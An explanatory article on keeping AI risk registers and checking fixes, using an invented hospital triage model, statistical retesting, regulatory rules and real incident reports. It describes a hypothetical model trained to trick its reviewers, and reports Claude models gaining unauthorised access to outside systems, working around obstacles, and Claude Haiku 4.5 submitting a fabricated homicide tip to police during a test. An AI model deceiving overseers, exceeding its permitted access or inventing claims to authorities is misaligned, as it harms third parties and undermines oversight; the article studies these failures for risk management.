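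Some risks enter a register before anyone has observed them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers, and the model later acts harmfully to achieve its own goals. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the risk deserves substantial investment in further measurement and mitigation. The rating is a good reason to investigate, but its weakness is that a failure scores higher for being hard to detect, so a lack of evidence can never lower the score.

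An entry for a suspicion should have "unknown" in the rate field, since readers may mistake a blank or a guessed "low" for a finding. It should also give the reason for the suspicion and the result that would confirm or weaken it. The hospital may suspect that its model does worse on translated letters, which the test did not include. The owner's first task would be to collect 100 such letters and have specialists label them. If the model got all 100 right, the rate would change from "unknown" to "probably below 3%", and the hospital would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

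## Who keeps the record and how a fix is checked

The invented hospital's entry on scanned letters is open, and the head of outpatient services owns it. An entry like this can stay open for years if nobody has to take the next step. Engineers avoid that by moving each failure through a fixed series of stages and closing it only when there is evidence that the fix worked.

### From the report to the retest

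The best-known procedure for recording failures and checking fixes is the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), which the US government introduced for the Department of Defense, including the Navy, in 1985. Staff report each failure on a standard form, engineers look for the root cause, and someone makes a fix and verifies that it works. If the failure recurs, engineers analyse it again, so they call the system a closed loop. A FRACAS collects failures that have happened, unlike failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from possible failures.

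| Stage | At the invented hospital | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| **Assign** | The head of outpatient services takes the entry | A name and a deadline |
| **Analyse** | A clerk retypes the failed letters to test the suspected cause | A result that supports the cause |
| **Fix** | The supplier replaces the text-extraction software and retrains the model on scanned letters; a nurse rereads scanned letters labelled routine until then | A list of everything that changed |
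| **Verify** | Specialists check the new version's labels | A result that meets a threshold set beforehand |
| **Close or accept** | The medical director decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable | A signed decision and a review date |

The nurse's second reading needs a test too. The hospital can take urgent letters that the model labelled routine, slip them into the nurse's pile, and count how many the nurse catches.

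### Fresh letters for the retest

Rerunning the 45 scanned letters that failed in the first test would be a poor check of the new version. The old version got five of them right on a second run. The supplier has also studied these letters to find out what went wrong, so the new version could pass all 45 and still fail on new letters.

The hospital therefore draws another 300 scanned letters at random from its incoming post. Before the retest, it decides that the fix will pass if the top of the confidence interval is below 5%. The new version gets six letters wrong, or 2%, with an interval of roughly 1% to 4%. The fix passes, and the drop from 12% is far too large to be due to chance.

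The 45 old letters are still worth keeping. If many of them fail again after some later update, the old fault has probably returned.

### Twenty new errors on typed letters

Retraining can change how a model handles any kind of input, including kinds it used to get right, so the hospital also runs the new version on the 1,700 typed letters from the first test. The marks show 20 new errors, and a specialist rereads those letters and confirms that the errors are real.

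| 1,700 typed letters | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 1,625 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 7 | 48 |

The new version corrects seven of the 55 old errors and adds 20 new ones, so the total rises to 68 and the error rate from 3.2% to 4%. Someone who compared only the two rates might dismiss the rise as chance, because the difference would be about 1.2 standard errors if the rates came from two separate samples of 1,700 letters.

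But both versions sorted the same letters, so the hospital can make a paired comparison, which uses only the 27 letters whose result changed. If the two versions were equally good, a change in either direction would be equally likely. With *b* new errors and *c* corrected ones, the difference in standard errors is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (20 − 7) / √27 ≈ 2.5

Statisticians call this McNemar's test. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 7 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse on typed letters. A check on 300 typed letters would probably have missed the difference, because only about five results would have changed.

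Some of the 20 may still be random slips, which repeated runs of both versions would reveal.

### Is the new version better overall?

The hospital receives 2,000 scanned and 8,000 typed letters a month. With the new version, monthly errors should drop from 240 to 40 on scans and rise from about 260 to 320 on typed letters, reducing the total from about 500 to 360.

That apparent improvement may not help urgent patients. Suppose 15 of the 20 new errors are urgent letters labelled routine, and only one of the seven corrected errors was of that kind. The new version would then miss about 66 more urgent typed letters a month. If a third of the errors on scans are still missed urgent letters, it would miss about 67 fewer urgent scanned letters. The new version would therefore leave almost as many urgent patients in the slow queue as the old one.

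The hospital could keep most of the benefit by using the new version for scans and the old one for typed letters, since the mail system records each letter's format. That would reduce the total to about 300 errors a month, but the hospital would have two versions to maintain and retest.

### What to enter as residual risk

If the hospital uses the new version for everything, the entry on scanned letters should give the remaining failure rate of 2%, its interval, the version tested and the estimate of 40 errors a month. It should also keep the old figure of 12%, so that later readers can see what the fix achieved. The typed letters need a separate entry, with a failure rate of 4% (3% to 5%). A single line saying that errors fell from 5% to 3.6% of all letters would hide the regression on typed letters.

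The residual risk depends on safeguards as well as the failure rate. An estimated 13 of the 40 monthly errors on scans are missed urgent letters. If the nurse keeps rereading scans and catches nine out of ten of these, one or two will get through each month, but all 13 will get through if the hospital ends the second reading because the model has improved.

An entry should be marked "closed" when the retest met its threshold. It should be marked "accepted" when a known failure remains and a named person has decided to tolerate it. That person should be someone responsible for patients' care, because the supplier and the engineers who made the fix have an interest in declaring the problem solved. The entry should also list what would reopen it, such as a new model version or a new referral form.

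### What the rules require

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls on organisations to rank documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and to plan a response to the most important ones. They can mitigate a risk, transfer it (for example through insurance), avoid it or accept it. The framework also calls on them to document residual risks for buyers and users, track incidents and errors, and inform the people affected.

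The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. It covers the same cycle of identifying, assessing, treating, monitoring and recording risks. It offers guidance, not requirements, so an organisation can't be certified for following it.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 9* page covers the duty to have a risk management system and includes the EU's 2026 changes. Those changes postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk management duties for the listed uses are otherwise unchanged.

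Article 9 applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name. They must test a system before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", in the wording reprinted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. A provider therefore can't choose a pass mark to fit the results.

The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Providers must design out risks as far as technically feasible before relying on controls such as the nurse's second reading. But the article gives no figure for an acceptable risk, and the provider makes the first judgement.

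Developers can voluntarily use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Signatories define in advance how much risk they will accept, assign responsibility for managing it, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These deadlines start when the company learns of its model's involvement, so they give it little reason to find incidents quickly.

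### Who writes, who reads and what is missing

A risk register is usually an internal document. Other records reach different readers and omit different things.

| Record | Written by | Read by | Often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal risk register** | Risk owners and safety staff | Managers and auditors | Failures that nobody reported |
| **System card** | The model's developer | Customers, researchers and journalists | Most individual cases; failures found after release |
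| **Outside flaw report** | A researcher or user | The developer, and sometimes other companies or the public | Internal logs; the failure rate in use |
| **Clinical failure review** | Clinicians and safety staff | The hospital's safety committee | The supplier's logs and settings; failure rates |

A system card describes a model and its test results at release. The developer chooses what to include, and the card can soon be out of date. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to publish more often than that.

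Outsiders may find failures that a developer missed, but they often have no good way to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report that makes a failure easier to reproduce and prioritise. It also calls for developers to run disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers who follow the rules, since some researchers fear lawsuits or losing their accounts. Its third proposal is a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because the same flaw may exist in several companies' models. An outside report is usually good evidence that a failure can happen, but its author can't see how often it happens to other users.

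Clinical failure reviews are closest to what the invented hospital needs. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences to reconstruct what went wrong in a case without blaming individuals. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts this practice to errors and near misses involving AI. A clinician records the input, the output, the output that would have been safe, and the actual or possible harm. Investigators add the model version and logs if they can get them. If they can't, they continue the review and record the gap as a possible weakness in the hospital's own controls.

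The reviewers then classify the event by its trigger, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care and the corrective action. In one illustrative case, a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis asked for more methotrexate, which patients with this condition take weekly. Her pill bottle was wrongly labeled for daily use, and Claude Opus 4.7 recommended a refill for daily use, which could have killed her. The trigger was her incomplete medication history and the wrong label, and the mechanism was the model's deference to that label. The corrective actions include a fixed rule that checks how often the patient takes methotrexate and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills, neither of which requires changing the model.

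Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications across five such cases. This is weak evidence that other hospitals would agree, because the raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, including the one who wrote the first draft. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method prospectively. They want the reviewers to be independent of the AI's developers and to have the authority to assign and track corrective actions, since otherwise a review may describe a failure without preventing the next one. In the United States, the law may protect the review documents, which encourages staff to speak openly but may make it harder for other hospitals to learn from the case unless someone shares an anonymised version.

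Public incident databases reach more people, but they depend heavily on press coverage. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort the responses described in 6,893 incident entries, each represented by one news article. They had to add four categories to an existing list of risk mitigations, including legal action and "Avoidance & Denial". Depending on the database, 77% to 81% of the entries contained at least one response in these new categories. The study did not check whether anyone carried out the reported responses or whether they worked, so a reader of these databases may learn that a company promised a fix, but not whether the fix passed a retest.

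### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Its task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

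The model wrote in a tip that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields blank. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the centre that vets tips.

*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and alerted the police nine days later, on 7 October. Anthropic says it alerted them on 8 October, the day it met with them, and that it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. The company could have warned the police before finishing its review, but most of the delay came before it knew about the tip.

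The order of Anthropic's search probably explains much of that delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a review of transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later added other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, looking first for incidents as severe as those it had already reported and then for milder ones. Starting with the most dangerous failures makes sense, but people affected by a less severe one may wait months to hear about it.

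A complete archive of transcripts is useful for finding failures only if someone searches the right part of it for the right kind of failure. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and in July reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, as it reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

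Anthropic and the police judge the false tip differently. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the earlier security incidents and their real-world impact minimal. It attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It thinks the model was only producing example content in the case of the tip and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change.

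The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They accept that their safeguards limited the impact but consider the incident no less serious, because the model posed as a person with knowledge of a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

The two views are compatible, since Anthropic is mainly assessing the model's motives and the damage done, while the police are also considering what a false tip could do to an investigation. A spam filter stopped this tip, but a more detailed one might have got through. A risk register should therefore rate possible harm separately from actual harm, and the people who could be harmed should have a say in the rating.

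Outsiders can't easily check how common such actions are. Rijo points out that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Details can also change in retelling. The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations affected, whereas Anthropic wrote only that it had briefed the White House. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

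Anthropic shut down the automated process behind the tip, added a validation step for future tests and is changing its training. It also built a tool that blocked all the reported cases in the company's tests, which is like rerunning the hospital's 45 old letters. The company has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". To confirm that, it would need to test the tool on cases its builders had never seen and count the legitimate actions it wrongly blocks.
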